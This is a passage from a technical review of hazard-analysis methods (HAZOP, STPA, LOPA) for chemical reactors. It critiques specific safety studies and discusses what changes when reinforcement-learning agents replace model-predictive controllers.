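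Marques and Alvarez left the causes column out of the worksheet because they wanted a safeguard that depended on the state of the reactor, whatever had disturbed it. They also considered no "less" deviations, so the worksheet omits the cold reactor full of unreacted feed. It also omits "no coolant flow", the deviation behind the T2 explosion. The controller sets the coolant flow, whereas all three deviations in the worksheet concern variables it cannot change. The study therefore tests how well the controller handles external disturbances, but not whether its own actions could create a hazard.

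### From a recommendation to an inequality

The recommendation was to combine three measurements into one safety index and keep the index below a threshold:

$$S(x) = 200\left(\frac{T}{323.5}\right)^2 + 100\left(\frac{T_C}{305.2}\right)^2 + 25\left(\frac{\eta}{3.89}\right)^2 \le 320.$$

Here $T$ is the reactor temperature, $T_C$ the temperature of the jacket fluid and $\eta$ the viscosity of the polymer. The denominators are their values in normal operation. The reactor temperature has the largest weight because it matters most for runaway. Marques and Alvarez chose the weights and the threshold empirically and give no derivation.

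The control software has three layers. At the top, an economic optimiser searches for the most profitable steady state about once an hour. A middle layer turns that result into targets the plant can reach, and the MPC at the bottom adjusts the two flows every few minutes. The MPC is designed to keep the temperature between 323.5 and 326 K and the viscosity between 3.5 and 4.15, but it can leave these zones at a heavy penalty in its objective.

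The safety constraint applies only in the economic optimiser, so it rules out unsafe target operating points but does not limit the path the reactor takes between targets. If a fault pushed the index above 320 ten minutes after the optimiser had run, only the MPC's temperature and viscosity zones would constrain the reactor until the next run.

Normal operation also violates the constraint, because each fraction then equals 1 and the index is 200 + 100 + 25 = 325, above the threshold of 320. To satisfy the constraint by cooling the reactor alone, the optimiser would have to lower the reactor temperature to about 319.4 K. This may explain why some of the controlled temperatures in the results are around 321 K, below the bottom of the MPC's zone. Marques and Alvarez describe the index as penalising deviations from the steady state, so the formula may have been meant to contain $T - 323.5$ in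 place of $T$, and likewise for the other two variables. But then the reactor temperature would have to be about 409 K away from normal to bring the index to 320 by itself, and the constraint would never have any effect.

The viscosity term is also a weakness, because viscosity falls as the reactor heats up, so this part of the index improves as the danger grows. The MPC's linear model gives a rough estimate of the effect, if its flows are in litres per second as in the plots by Marques and Alvarez. Raising the initiator flow by about 20% would eventually warm the reactor by 0.85 K and reduce the viscosity from 3.89 to 3.5. The temperature term would rise by about 1.0 and the warmer jacket would add at most about 0.6, but the viscosity term would fall by about 4.8. An optimiser could therefore lower its safety index by adding initiator, which makes the reactor hotter.

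Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had developed this kind of index earlier, under the name Safeness Index. Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, applied it to a simulated flash drum, a vessel that separates a mixture into vapour and liquid:

$$S(x) = 1000\left(\frac{\max(0,\,T-T_s)}{T_s}\right)^2 + 3000\left(\frac{\max(0,\,P-P_s)}{P_s}\right)^2.$$

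This index is zero in normal operation, at $T_s$ = 25°C and $P_s$ = 10 bar, and rises only when the temperature or pressure is too high. The drum's relief valve opens at 10.5 bar, where the index is 7.5 if the temperature is normal, so Garcia set the limit at 6 to leave some room for error. The MPC includes this limit as a constraint and checks it over the next ten half-second steps. When Garcia reduced the vapour outlet's opening from 50% to 35%, the index went over 6 for a few seconds, the controller cut the heating to zero, and the pressure stayed below 10.5 bar. With the outlet only 10% open, the relief valve opened.

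*Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* proves that its controllers always bring the process back below the threshold after it has gone above. *Integrating Dynamic Risk Assessment with Explicit Model Predictive Control via Chance-Constrained Programming* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with one that the software adjusts as its estimate of the risk changes.

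### The three scenarios

Marques and Alvarez introduced each disturbance after 110 hours of simulated operation:

| Scenario | Disturbance | Reactor temperature without the controller | Reactor temperature with MPC and the constraint | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter feed | 330 to 334 K | 331.5 K | About 321 K | Less initiator, more coolant |
| More initiator | 0.589 to 0.658 mol/L | Not stated | 322.5 K, up from 321.4 K | More initiator, more coolant |
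| Hotter coolant | 295 to 301 K | About 331 K | 323.5 K | Both flows cut to their minimum |

In the second scenario, the new concentration is 0.689 mol/L in the description of the tests but 0.658 mol/L in the results, so the increase was either 17% or 12%.

Reducing coolant flow in response to hotter coolant seems odd at first. At 301 K the coolant is still more than 20 K colder than the reactor, so a lower flow removes less heat. Cutting the initiator may already have slowed the reaction so much that the reactor needed less cooling. Whether reducing the flow is safe depends on how much the reaction has slowed, so the action would fit naturally in an STPA table of unsafe control actions.

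The controller clearly helped, by 10.5 K in the first scenario and about 7.5 K in the third. But these figures compare a reactor with no controller to one with both MPC and the safety constraint. Marques and Alvarez do not report a run with MPC alone, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed. The MPC already had an upper temperature limit of 326 K and might have produced much the same temperatures without the HAZOP.

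Any loss of performance from the constraint is also unknown, because the study gives no production rate, conversion or profit with or without it. The only hint is that the viscosity stayed at its upper limit in the hotter-feed run. Although the purpose was to prevent thermal runaway, the study reports no runaway even without the controller. The hottest reactor was 8 K above normal. A harder test would have used a disturbance large enough to make the uncontrolled reactor run away, then looked for the point at which the controller could no longer prevent it.

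### If an RL agent replaced the MPC

Researchers have trained RL agents on styrene polymerisation too (see "Agents trained to avoid thermal runaway"), so replacing control software with an agent here is realistic. The effect would depend on how much of the software the agent replaced. If it replaced only the bottom layer, the economic optimiser would still apply the safety constraint to the targets, and the agent would try to reach them.

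An agent that replaced all three layers would have no optimisation problem in which to put the inequality. The designers would have to build a shield or subtract a penalty from the reward, for example

$$r = \text{profit} - \lambda \max(0,\; S(x) - 320).$$

With the published numbers, the agent would incur a penalty of $5\lambda$ at every step of normal operation. It could reduce that penalty by cooling the reactor, or by adding initiator and lowering the viscosity. The existing optimiser has the same incentive, but an engineer can find it in the equations. With a neural policy, it would show only in the agent's behaviour.

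Corrections would also take longer with an RL agent. An engineer who changed the threshold from 320 to 330 would see the effect the next time the optimiser ran, whereas an agent would need retraining and fresh tests. Each scenario would also need more than one run, because two agents trained with the same reward can differ greatly, as Bo and colleagues found in 20 training runs, while the MPC always responds the same way to the same conditions. The MPC in this study also has a proof of stability that holds if its model is accurate, and an ordinary neural policy has no such proof.

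The agent would probably exceed the temperature limit during training. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) describes a simulated reactor, based on a real accident, that had to stay below 480 K. Exceeding 480 K ended the training episode and added 100,000 to the cost, yet the agent did so at least once in each of its two trials.

The three HAZOP deviations would still apply, but the missing column for causes would matter more because the agent's decisions would belong in it.

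### When the control loop makes a disturbance worse

In *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018) at the Slovak University of Technology developed a procedure that simulates each HAZOP deviation twice, first without the control system and then with it switched on. If analysts simulate only the controlled plant, they cannot tell whether a dangerous result comes from the disturbance or from the controller's response. LOPA, or layer of protection analysis, examines the successive safeguards between a fault and an accident, the innermost of which is ordinary process control.

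Their example is a two-cubic-metre reactor in which propylene oxide reacts with water to make propylene glycol. It normally runs at 86°C and must not exceed 97°C, where much of the mixture would evaporate. A proportional-integral (PI) controller, which is PID control without the derivative term, adjusts the coolant flow according to the temperature error $e$:

$$\text{coolant flow} = \text{normal flow} + k_c\, e(t) + \frac{k_c}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(s)\,ds.$$

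Danko and colleagues changed the feed of propylene oxide in four ways, chosen because the stability of the process changes near those values. A year later, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2019), in *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification*, added a risk score to each, combining its likelihood with the size of the loss:

| Change in feed | Bare process | With PI control | Risk score |
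|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | No oscillation reported | Returns to 86°C | 3 |
| +66% | Temperature oscillates | Returns to 86°C | 3 |
| +120% | Settles at a lower temperature | Temporary oscillations | 6 |
| −17% | No oscillation reported | Permanent oscillations, overpressure | 24 |

The controller recovered the process from the 66% increase but made the last two cases worse. The smallest of the four disturbances, a reduction in the feed of a reactant, has by far the highest risk score. A HAZOP team might easily dismiss such a reduction as harmless.

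The 2019 study explains the result with a map of coolant flow against propylene oxide flow, divided into regions where the process has a stable steady state, oscillates or is unstable. A disturbance moves the plant along the propylene oxide axis. The controller then changes the coolant flow to bring the temperature back to 86°C, which moves the plant along the coolant axis. In the −17% case, this change follows the controller's formula but takes the plant into a region of oscillation.

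The worksheet in the same study lists the cooling control loop as a safeguard, even though it starts the oscillations. A HAZOP team that assumed the loop had failed, as teams do with other active protection, would find no oscillation at −17%, because this hazard occurs only when the loop is working. STPA covers such cases more directly, since analysts using it look for contexts in which a correctly executed command is unsafe. Danko and colleagues recommend reconsidering the cooling system and using more advanced control. They report results for only one tuning of the controller, so a different tuning might have avoided some of these problems.

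The same pair of simulations would work for a neural controller, because the analyst doesn't need to understand the policy to switch it on and off. Choosing the disturbances would be harder. Danko and colleagues could calculate where the process changes its stability and test there, but a neural policy may also change its behaviour at points that an analysis of the process alone would not reveal.

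A HAZOP team is still needed when simulation is available. De Azevedo, de Souza and Pinto (2022), in *Process Hazard Analysis Based on Modeling and Simulation Tools*, simulated equipment malfunctions in a propene polymerisation process and compared the results with the judgements of two HAZOP teams. In 60% of the cases where simulation and team differed significantly, the team had been unsure and had asked for a simulation. In the rest, the team would presumably have gone ahead with a wrong estimate. But the teams also thought of later effects, such as what might happen when operators restart the plant after a failure. The simulations missed these because each one introduced a malfunction and never returned the plant to normal.

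### Neural networks that help the analysts

HAZOP teams normally consider one failure at a time, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A plant with ten possible faults, each with five possible sizes, has 50 scenarios with a single fault, 1,125 with two faults at once and 15,000 with three. Yet according to *Toward HaZOP 4.0 approach* (2020), a study of an industrial styrene process, accident investigations show that almost all major accidents involved multiple failures or domino effects.

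Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues (2024), from Shiraz University, TU Dresden and the ADEPP Academy, use neural networks to analyse these combinations in *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes*. They simulated a real styrene polymerisation plant while varying the causes of deviations, their sizes and their combinations. They calculated indexes of how bad each scenario's outcome was and sorted the scenarios into three severity levels. Networks trained on these results predict the indexes and severity level of a new scenario, so a HAZOP team can assess nearly any combination of failures without running another simulation.

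Here the neural network assists the analysts. It sends no commands to the plant and is not the subject of the hazard study. Its mistakes are easier to catch than a neural controller's, since the team can run the full simulation for any scenario that looks doubtful. The dangerous error would be to rate a severe combination as mild, because the team might then never look at it again. Any gaps in the simulator, such as a missing side reaction, also carry over to the network.

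Learned rules are an alternative that analysts can read. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, simulated failures in a plant that makes ethylene oxide, then had a program learn short if-then rules for recognising them. They scored each method by how reliably it ranks examples of a failure above other cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, the rules averaged 0.92 and a neural network 0.83. When the program could use every simulated variable, including ones that real plants seldom measure, the rules scored 0.94 and no longer beat some of the other methods, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees and scored 0.97.

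Amblard and colleagues suggest checking a HAZOP at the design stage with a related set of rules that link failures to their downstream effects. One rule links a leak before the compressor to a high concentration of ethylene oxide, which could make the gas mixture flammable. An engineer can compare such a rule with a row of the worksheet. Some of the learned rules were misleading, so the engineer would also have to check the rules against the worksheet. The method also assumes that failures never coincide, an assumption Mokhtarname and colleagues set out to remove.

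More recent software gives AI a larger part in the study. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source platform on which AI agents design chemical plants, has the agents carry out a HAZOP of every piping and instrumentation diagram. They must first simulate the whole plant, then draw the diagrams with their control loops and interlocks, and then list the deviations, causes, safeguards and actions. Each action must be closed or assigned to an owner with a reason for leaving it open.

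## STPA on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated plant of five connected units, so a fault in one can disrupt another. Agbo and Mehrpouyan (*Conflict Analysis and Resolution of Safety and Security Boundary Conditions*, 2022) applied a version of STPA to the plant's reactor, then used a logic solver to look for conflicts involving the safety limits. They did not analyse a learned controller. Researchers have trained RL agents on the same plant (see "Shields and constraints on simulated reactors and columns"), but without first doing this kind of study.

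### The simulated plant

Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman model in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993) as a test problem for control researchers. Eastman based it on a real process but altered some details to protect proprietary information, according to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022). Researchers still use the model. For example, *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tests fault detection on it.

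Four reactant gases, known only as A, C, D and E, enter the plant with a little inert gas, B. Two main reactions in the reactor make the liquid products G and H:

$$A + C + D \rightarrow G, \qquad A + C + E \rightarrow H.$$

Two more reactions produce a by-product, F, and all four release heat. A condenser cools the mixture leaving the reactor, and a separator splits it into liquid and gas. A compressor sends most of the gas back to the reactor, while a purge valve lets some out so that B and F do not accumulate. The liquid goes to a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product.

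The controller has 12 manipulated variables, mostly valves, and 41 measurements. Twenty-two of the measurements are continuous readings such as temperature, pressure and flow. The other 19 are compositions from analysers, which report every 6 or 15 minutes with a delay of the same length. The controller may therefore be slow to detect a change in the feed.

Downs and Vogel set limits on five variables. The program ends the run if any of them crosses a shutdown limit:

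| Variable | Normal operating limits | Shutdown limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | Up to 2,895 kPa | Above 3,000 kPa |
| Reactor temperature | Up to 150°C | Above 175°C |
| Reactor liquid | 11.8 to 21.3 m³ (50 to 100%) | Below 2 or above 24 m³ |
| Separator liquid | 3.3 to 9.0 m³ (30 to 100%) | Below 1 or above 12 m³ |
| Stripper liquid | 3.5 to 6.6 m³ (30 to 100%) | Below 1 or above 8 m³ |

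Without a controller, the plant soon reaches one of these limits. From the original starting point, it runs for at most 3.16 hours, according to *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, 2015). A widely used conventional control scheme keeps the plant running with 19 feedback loops.

Users can switch on 20 programmed disturbances, and Bathelt and colleagues added eight more. Several correspond to entries in a hazard study. Disturbance 6 cuts off the feed of A, which a HAZOP team would call "no flow". Disturbance 4 makes the reactor's cooling water warmer. Disturbance 14 makes the reactor's cooling-water valve stick, which would belong among the loss scenarios in STPA.

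Bathelt and colleagues also corrected a problem that matters for safety tests. The original program drew its random disturbances and measurement noise from the same sequence of random numbers, and some numerical solvers used more of that sequence than others. Two people testing a controller against the same random disturbance could therefore get different temperatures and pressures simply because they chose different solvers. The revised program uses separate sequences. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* notes that with the random disturbances off, repeated runs differ only in measurement noise. Repeating a test of a sudden feed change ten times under those conditions therefore adds little to running it once.

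### What the simulation leaves out

Because a run ends at the shutdown limit, the model cannot show what would happen if the shutdown system failed. It does not calculate whether the reactor would burst, how much a relief valve would discharge or how far a toxic cloud would travel. A simulated shutdown represents a protective layer working as intended, so the number of shutdowns measures how often a controller relies on that layer, not how many accidents it would cause.

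The simulation also includes only four fixed reactions, so an unexpected fifth, like the second reaction at T2, cannot occur. The chemicals are identified only by letters, so a HAZOP team could not tell how poisonous or flammable a leak would be.

Some newer models include more of the protective equipment. *OperAItor* (2026) uses a simulated reactor and distillation plant with redundant pumps, equipment failures, an emergency blowdown valve and a simplified relief valve. But the reaction absorbs heat, so the plant is unsuitable for studying thermal runaway.

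### Losses, hazards and control actions

Agbo and Mehrpouyan used STPA-SafeSec, a variant of STPA that covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. On the safety side, they began with five losses: injury or death, damage to equipment, damage to the product, lost money and a contaminated environment. They linked these to five hazards:

- the reactor operates beyond its set points;
- the plant cannot keep its process variables within their thresholds;
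- a large volume of chemicals enters the reactor;
- the reactor's product and discharge valves are open at the same time;
- the plant releases contaminated material.

The control structure consists of the reactor, its controller, and the sensors and valves that connect them. From Downs and Vogel's control objectives, Agbo and Mehrpouyan derived five control actions and asked the four STPA questions about each. Three of the results were:

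| Control action | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep process variables at desired values | Plant operates with variables out of bounds | Sensor fails, or its signal does not reach the controller |
| Minimise valve movement | Valves open and close without restraint | Poor feedback leads the controller to open the product and waste valves together |
| Reduce variation in feed rates under disturbances | Disturbances increase the feed rates | Control system cannot stabilise the feeds |

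These control actions, such as "minimise valve movement", are goals, whereas STPA requires commands that a controller can send to a valve. The unsafe control actions also lack the context that the *STPA Handbook* requires. With that context, an entry might read "the controller reduces the reactor's cooling water while the reactor is above 150°C". Forbidding that command in that context gives a rule that a shield could check before every action. "Plant operates with variables out of bounds" gives no such rule, because it does not identify which command was wrong.

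### Safety limits taken from a normal run

Agbo and Mehrpouyan then assigned a safe range to each of 12 quantities. They ran the plant for 50 simulated hours without disturbances and took its normal behaviour as the reference. They repeated the run with disturbance 1, which changes the proportions of A and C in a mixed feed, with disturbance 11, which varies the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and with disturbance 13, a slow drift in the reaction rates. Some of the results were:

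| Quantity | "Safe" range | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 11 | Disturbance 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A (%) | 24 to 30 | 28 to 100 | 28 to 100 | 10 to 45 |
| Reactor pressure (kPa) | 2,800 to 3,000 | 2,760 to 2,820 | 2,780 to 2,960 | 2,500 to 2,900 |
| Reactor level (%) | 54 to 55 | 62 to 68 | 64 to 69 | 64 to 69 |
| Stripper level (%) | 46 to 54 | 30 to 70 | −30 to 50 | 10 to 80 |
| Price | 100 to 120 | 50 to 250 | 50 to 300 | 40 to 300 |

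Each disturbance took the plant outside several safe ranges, but most of these violations are weak evidence of danger. The ranges describe how the plant behaves when nothing goes wrong, so almost any disturbance will violate them. A reactor pressure of 2,760 kPa counts as a violation, although low pressure doesn't threaten the vessel. The starting pressure in Downs and Vogel's paper, 2,705 kPa, would also count as a violation. The reactor level has the same range as product quality, which suggests a copying error.

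The increase in feed A may have been the right response. Disturbance 1 reduces the share of A in the mixed feed, and the controller can compensate by opening the separate A valve. An agent penalised for leaving the 24 to 30% range would learn to avoid that correction.

The −30% stripper level probably marks the one real shutdown. Downs and Vogel's limits put 30% at 3.5 m³ and 100% at 6.6 m³, so the level can be negative while liquid remains, and the shutdown volume of 1 m³ corresponds to about −26%. None of the ranges for disturbances 1 and 13 crosses a shutdown limit. But the 12 quantities leave out the reactor temperature and the separator level, which are two of the plant's five shutdown variables. Leaving out temperature is a serious omission because all four reactions in the reactor release heat.

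### Encoding the limits for a solver

Under the test that Agbo and Mehrpouyan adopt from Thomas, constraints conflict when giving a command and withholding it both lead to harm in the same context. A broken limit alone is not a conflict. Their example is a bank door that must stay shut when it detects metal but must open in a fire. If someone carrying metal needs to escape a fire, both opening the door and keeping it shut break a rule.

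To find conflicts automatically, they used conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method for deciding whether a set of true-or-false statements can all hold together. The input is a list of clauses, each of which joins statements with "or", and every clause must be true. One of their examples is

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor b),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Suppose the solver starts by setting $b$ to false. The first clause then requires $a$ to be true and the second requires it to be false. The solver responds by adding a new clause, $b$, which rules out that starting choice, and it goes back and continues from there. If it runs out of choices, the statements are incompatible.

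Each limit on the plant becomes one statement. Here $l_1$ stands for "feed A is at least 24%" and $l_2$ for "feed A is at most 30%". The pairs $l_3, l_4$ and $l_5, l_6$ do the same for feeds C and D. Agbo and Mehrpouyan describe the production of G in normal operation as $D_1$ and under disturbances as $D_3$:

$$D_1 = (l_1 \land l_2) \lor (l_3 \land l_4) \lor (l_5 \land l_6)$$

$$D_3 = (l_1 \land \lnot l_2) \lor (\lnot l_3 \land l_4) \lor (l_5 \land l_6)$$

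They then traced the statements' truth values in a graph and marked a conflict wherever the same statement was both true and false. For example, $l_2$ is true in normal operation but false once feed A exceeds 30%.

The formulas do not produce this conflict, because if feed D stays within its range, $l_5$ and $l_6$ are true, and both $D_1$ and $D_3$ hold whatever happens to A and C. The mistake is the "or" between the brackets, which means production counts as normal as long as any one feed is in range. With "and", the solver would report a contradiction, but only because feed A cannot be both below and above 30%. Comparing two columns of the table shows that the disturbed run left the range.

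Agbo and Mehrpouyan conclude that disturbances 1, 11 and 13 should not be activated during production. Each disturbance is a switch in the simulator, but in a real plant it might be warm weather or a change in the raw material, which operators can't switch off. STPA assumes the worst-case environment, so the STPA remedy would be a better controller, a lower production rate or an earlier shutdown.

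### Checking constraints before training an agent

Conflict-checking would be more useful on constraints that a hazard study produced for different reasons. In the worked example, the textbook reactor's coolant could be no warmer than 295.3 K when the thermometer read 350 K, allowing a 2 K margin for sensor error. Suppose the designers also require coolant of at least 300 K at any reading of 350 K or below, to keep the reactor from going cold and filling with unreacted feed. Each rule is sensible, but no coolant temperature satisfies both at a reading of 350 K, which is the normal operating point.

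An MPC controller with these rules as hard limits would report that it had no solution, and a shield would have no permitted action. Penalties could hide the conflict. If the agent pays $\lambda_1$ for every kelvin above 295.3 K and $\lambda_2$ for every kelvin below 300 K, its penalty is

$$\lambda_1 \max(0,\,T_c - 295.3) + \lambda_2 \max(0,\,300 - T_c).$$

The temperature with the lowest total penalty is 295.3 K if $\lambda_1$ is larger and 300 K if $\lambda_2$ is larger. Training would proceed normally, so the designers might never learn that the ratio of the weights they chose had determined which hazard the agent guards against.

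A solver could find the problem in advance, but a plain true-or-false solver would treat "coolant at most 295.3 K" and "coolant at least 300 K" as unrelated statements that can both be true. The designers would have to add a clause that makes them mutually exclusive, or use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles the arithmetic itself. Even then, the solver would check only one moment at a time, so it would miss the textbook reactor's point of no return.

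The Tennessee Eastman plant would be harder to check in this way. Its designers supplied it as a program without equations, as *Controlled-Variable Selection based on Chaos Theory for the Tennessee Eastman Plant* (2021) notes, and it has 50 internal state variables. Analysts would have to estimate limits from simulations, because they could not rearrange a heat balance to find the safe coolant temperature as they can for the textbook reactor.

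### Process safety as a control problem

In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) make the general case for deriving constraints from a hazard study and giving them to a controller. They argue that a chemical plant exists to make chemicals and that safety constrains how it may do so. Accidents happen when nobody has identified one of these constraints or when the control system fails to enforce it.

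The main example is a batch reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its specification required it to sound an alarm and hold all its outputs steady if it detected any fault. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve. More reliable components would not have helped, because the computer did what its specification required.

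Leveson and Stephanopoulos list four things that a controller needs in order to enforce a constraint: a goal, a way to influence the process, a model of the process and a way to find out its state. MPC provides a natural place for each. For the Tennessee Eastman reactor, the goal might be to keep the predicted pressure $P$ below the shutdown limit for the next $N$ steps:

$$P_{t+k} \le 3{,}000\ \text{kPa} \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, N.$$

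The article does not test a reinforcement-learning controller. Its safety constraints also extend to management and regulation, for which no comparable model exists. By the article's own account, models of human controllers lag far behind those of physical processes.

They also want constraints that span several units, because separate limits on each vessel can miss a gradual build-up. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, more material entered one part of the plant than left it for several hours, and neither the operators nor any automatic system noticed in time. On the Tennessee Eastman plant, such a constraint would compare all the feeds with the product and purge flows. An agent that received only the current level in each vessel could not measure this balance directly.

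### STPA tables for a reactor and an oil vaporiser

In *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, Rodríguez and Díaz made one of the first attempts to adapt STPA to process plants. They found STPA's four original types of unsafe control action insufficient for valves that can take any position, so they added "more" and "less" as further types.

Rodríguez and Díaz's first example is a batch polymerisation reactor with two feeds, monomer and initiator, and one cooling-water valve. Each of the three flows can be as desired, too high, too low or zero, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The table marks 18 as hazardous. In all of them both feeds are flowing and the cooling is less than required, so one sentence can replace the table. Rodríguez and Díaz see an advantage over HAZOP. A HAZOP row for "no cooling water" lists a temperature rise, while their table also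 shows the nearest safe combination, which is to stop the feeds.

That advice could be dangerous because the table covers flows but not what is already in the reactor. Stopping the initiator does not remove the accumulated monomer and initiator, which can keep reacting without cooling. The batch at T2 exploded with all its ingredients already in the vessel. An agent whose shield used this table could let reactants build up and then rely on closing a valve.

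The tables also grow quickly as valves are added. A second reactor with five control valves needed 243 rows at three settings per valve. Applying the same method to the Tennessee Eastman plant's 12 manipulated variables would give $3^{12}$, or 531,441 rows, so analysts would need software to generate and reduce them.

Rodríguez and Díaz then compared their method with a published HAZOP of an oil vaporiser. They report that, for the situations studied, STPA found everything in the HAZOP and more. They say their table supports the HAZOP's recommendation of an alarm for low oil flow, but the table lists "no hazard" when oil flow is low and everything else is normal, which contradicts this. The HAZOP also used the guideword "other than" to consider what would happen if water entered with the oil. Their STPA had no entry for this, and they suggest adding "water is present" as a new hazard. However,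 an analyst would have to think of water before adding that hazard, whereas the guideword prompts the question.

### The dispute over HAZOP

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson, one of STPA's developers, argues that HAZOP rests on an outdated idea of what causes accidents. She says traditional methods look for failed components, human errors and deviations that lead to failures, but software seldom fails in this sense. Instead, it contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in situations where that is unsafe.

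Her main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators had replaced a reactor's catalyst and were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene when the ethylbenzene and the new catalyst began to react and produce gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The automatic controls were set up for normal operation and were of little use to the operators during the restart.

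A defender of HAZOP could answer that the method can find hazards even when nothing fails. Leveson calls it very powerful and acknowledges that it examines deviations as well as failures. Danko and colleagues used it with simulation to find dangerous oscillations in a reactor whose cooling controller was working correctly. At Moerdijk, a HAZOP worksheet would ordinarily have included "more pressure" and "no gas flow". The deeper problem was that everyone believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of an earlier catalyst, but the composition had changed and nobody had repeated the tests. An STPA team with the same belief could have missed the reaction too. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the hazard study and watching for changes that would invalidate them, which a HAZOP team could also do.

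The English batch reactor fits her argument better. A HAZOP team could have listed "computer holds the water flow steady during an alarm" as a cause of low cooling, but no guideword leads directly to it. STPA analysts ask when failing to increase the cooling water would be hazardous, and "just after adding catalyst" is an obvious answer.

Leveson considers a 2022 comparison of STPA and HAZOP by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific so far. Two experienced teams separately analysed the carbon dioxide removal system of a real fertiliser plant. The HAZOP took place before the plant started up and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because a valve supplying seal gas did not shut when another unit, the methanator, tripped. The HAZOP had not identified that the valve needed to shut in that case. The STPA team worked later, but it had only information from before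 start-up and did not know about the fire. It identified the causes and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and time.

This is good evidence that an expert HAZOP can miss a fault in automation logic that STPA finds, but weaker evidence about which method finds more hazards. Leveson gives no total for STPA to compare with the 436 actions, and she lists what the HAZOP missed but not what the STPA missed. The test also relied on a single incident involving automation, where STPA should be strongest. Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, also co-wrote the comparison.

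Leveson calls for more comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, including their costs, and accepts that STPA may need additions for the process industry. One addition could be a prompt to consider the wrong material in a pipe, such as water in the oil vaporiser.

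## Agents trained to avoid thermal runaway

Chemical engineers at the University of Pannonia in Hungary have trained RL agents to guard against thermal runaway, a hazard they chose in advance. In *Integration of resilience engineering and reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* (2024), an agent decides when to intervene in a batch reactor that polymerises styrene. Kummer lists two later studies in a talk on the group's work, *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*. Szatmári and colleagues (2025) applied RL to hierarchical process control, in which one controller sets targets for another. Fricz, Szatmári and colleagues (2026) studied "reactor runaway aware" agents, which rely on a runaway criterion, a mathematical test for whether a runaway is developing.

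### Runaway criteria

A temperature limit detects a runaway only once the reactor is hot. A runaway criterion is based on how the reactor would respond to a slight rise in temperature. If the reaction's heat output would increase more than the cooling, the reactor may be at risk even while its temperature is normal.

Kummer (2020), in *Development and application of thermal runaway criteria*, a doctoral thesis, compared the established criteria and added two new ones. Three of the established criteria are easy to try on the textbook reactor from the worked example if it runs as a batch, with no flow in or out:

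$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -k(T)\,c, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = 209.2\,k(T)\,c + 2.092\,(T_c - T).$$

The Van Heerden criterion compares slopes. It signals a runaway when one more kelvin would increase the heating rate by more than the cooling rate:

$$209.2\,k(T)\,c\,\frac{8750}{T^2} > 2.092.$$

The Strozzi-Zaldívar criterion uses the divergence of the two balances, which is the sum of each balance's sensitivity to its own variable:

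$$\text{div} = 209.2\,k(T)\,c\,\frac{8750}{T^2} - 2.092 - k(T).$$

The divergence shows whether many copies of the batch, each with a slightly different temperature and concentration, would cover a shrinking or growing range of states. While it is negative, the range shrinks, so small differences tend to die out. When it turns positive, the range starts to grow, and the criterion signals a runaway. Andriani, Pio and colleagues (2026), in *A refined divergence-based runaway detection criterion for tubular reactors*, developed this approach for reactors in which the mixture reacts as it travels along a tube.

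The inflection point criterion needs only the temperature curve. It signals a runaway when the temperature is rising and the rise is speeding up:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d^2T}{dt^2} > 0.$$

Suppose the batch starts at 320 K with 1 mol/L of reactant, and the temperature limit is again 370 K. Solving the balances numerically for two coolant temperatures gives these results:

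| Event | Coolant at 320 K | Coolant at 315 K |
|---|---|---|
| Van Heerden criterion signals | 8 s, at 322.7 K | 20 s, at 323.0 K |
| Strozzi-Zaldívar criterion signals | 11 s, at 323.6 K | 28 s, at 324.0 K |
| Inflection point criterion signals | 12 s, at 323.9 K | Never |
| Reactor passes 350 K | 61 s | Never |
| Reactor passes 370 K | 68 s | Never |
| Outcome | Runaway | Temperature peaks just below 334 K |

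With coolant at 320 K, all three criteria give nearly a minute's warning, whereas an alarm at 350 K gives seven seconds. If the controller switches to 280 K coolant when the divergence turns positive, the batch immediately cools at about 65 K/min. If it waits until 350 K, the same coolant is barely enough, and the temperature rises another half a kelvin before it falls. By 355 K, less than three seconds later, the coldest coolant can no longer keep the batch below 370 K.

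With the 25-second steps of the *PC-Gym* reactor, a controller would read 339 K at one step and more than 370 K at the next. Hierarchical control can add more delay. If the agent only sets a target for the coolant temperature and a PID loop takes ten seconds to reach it, a correct decision at 350 K comes too late.

### False alarms

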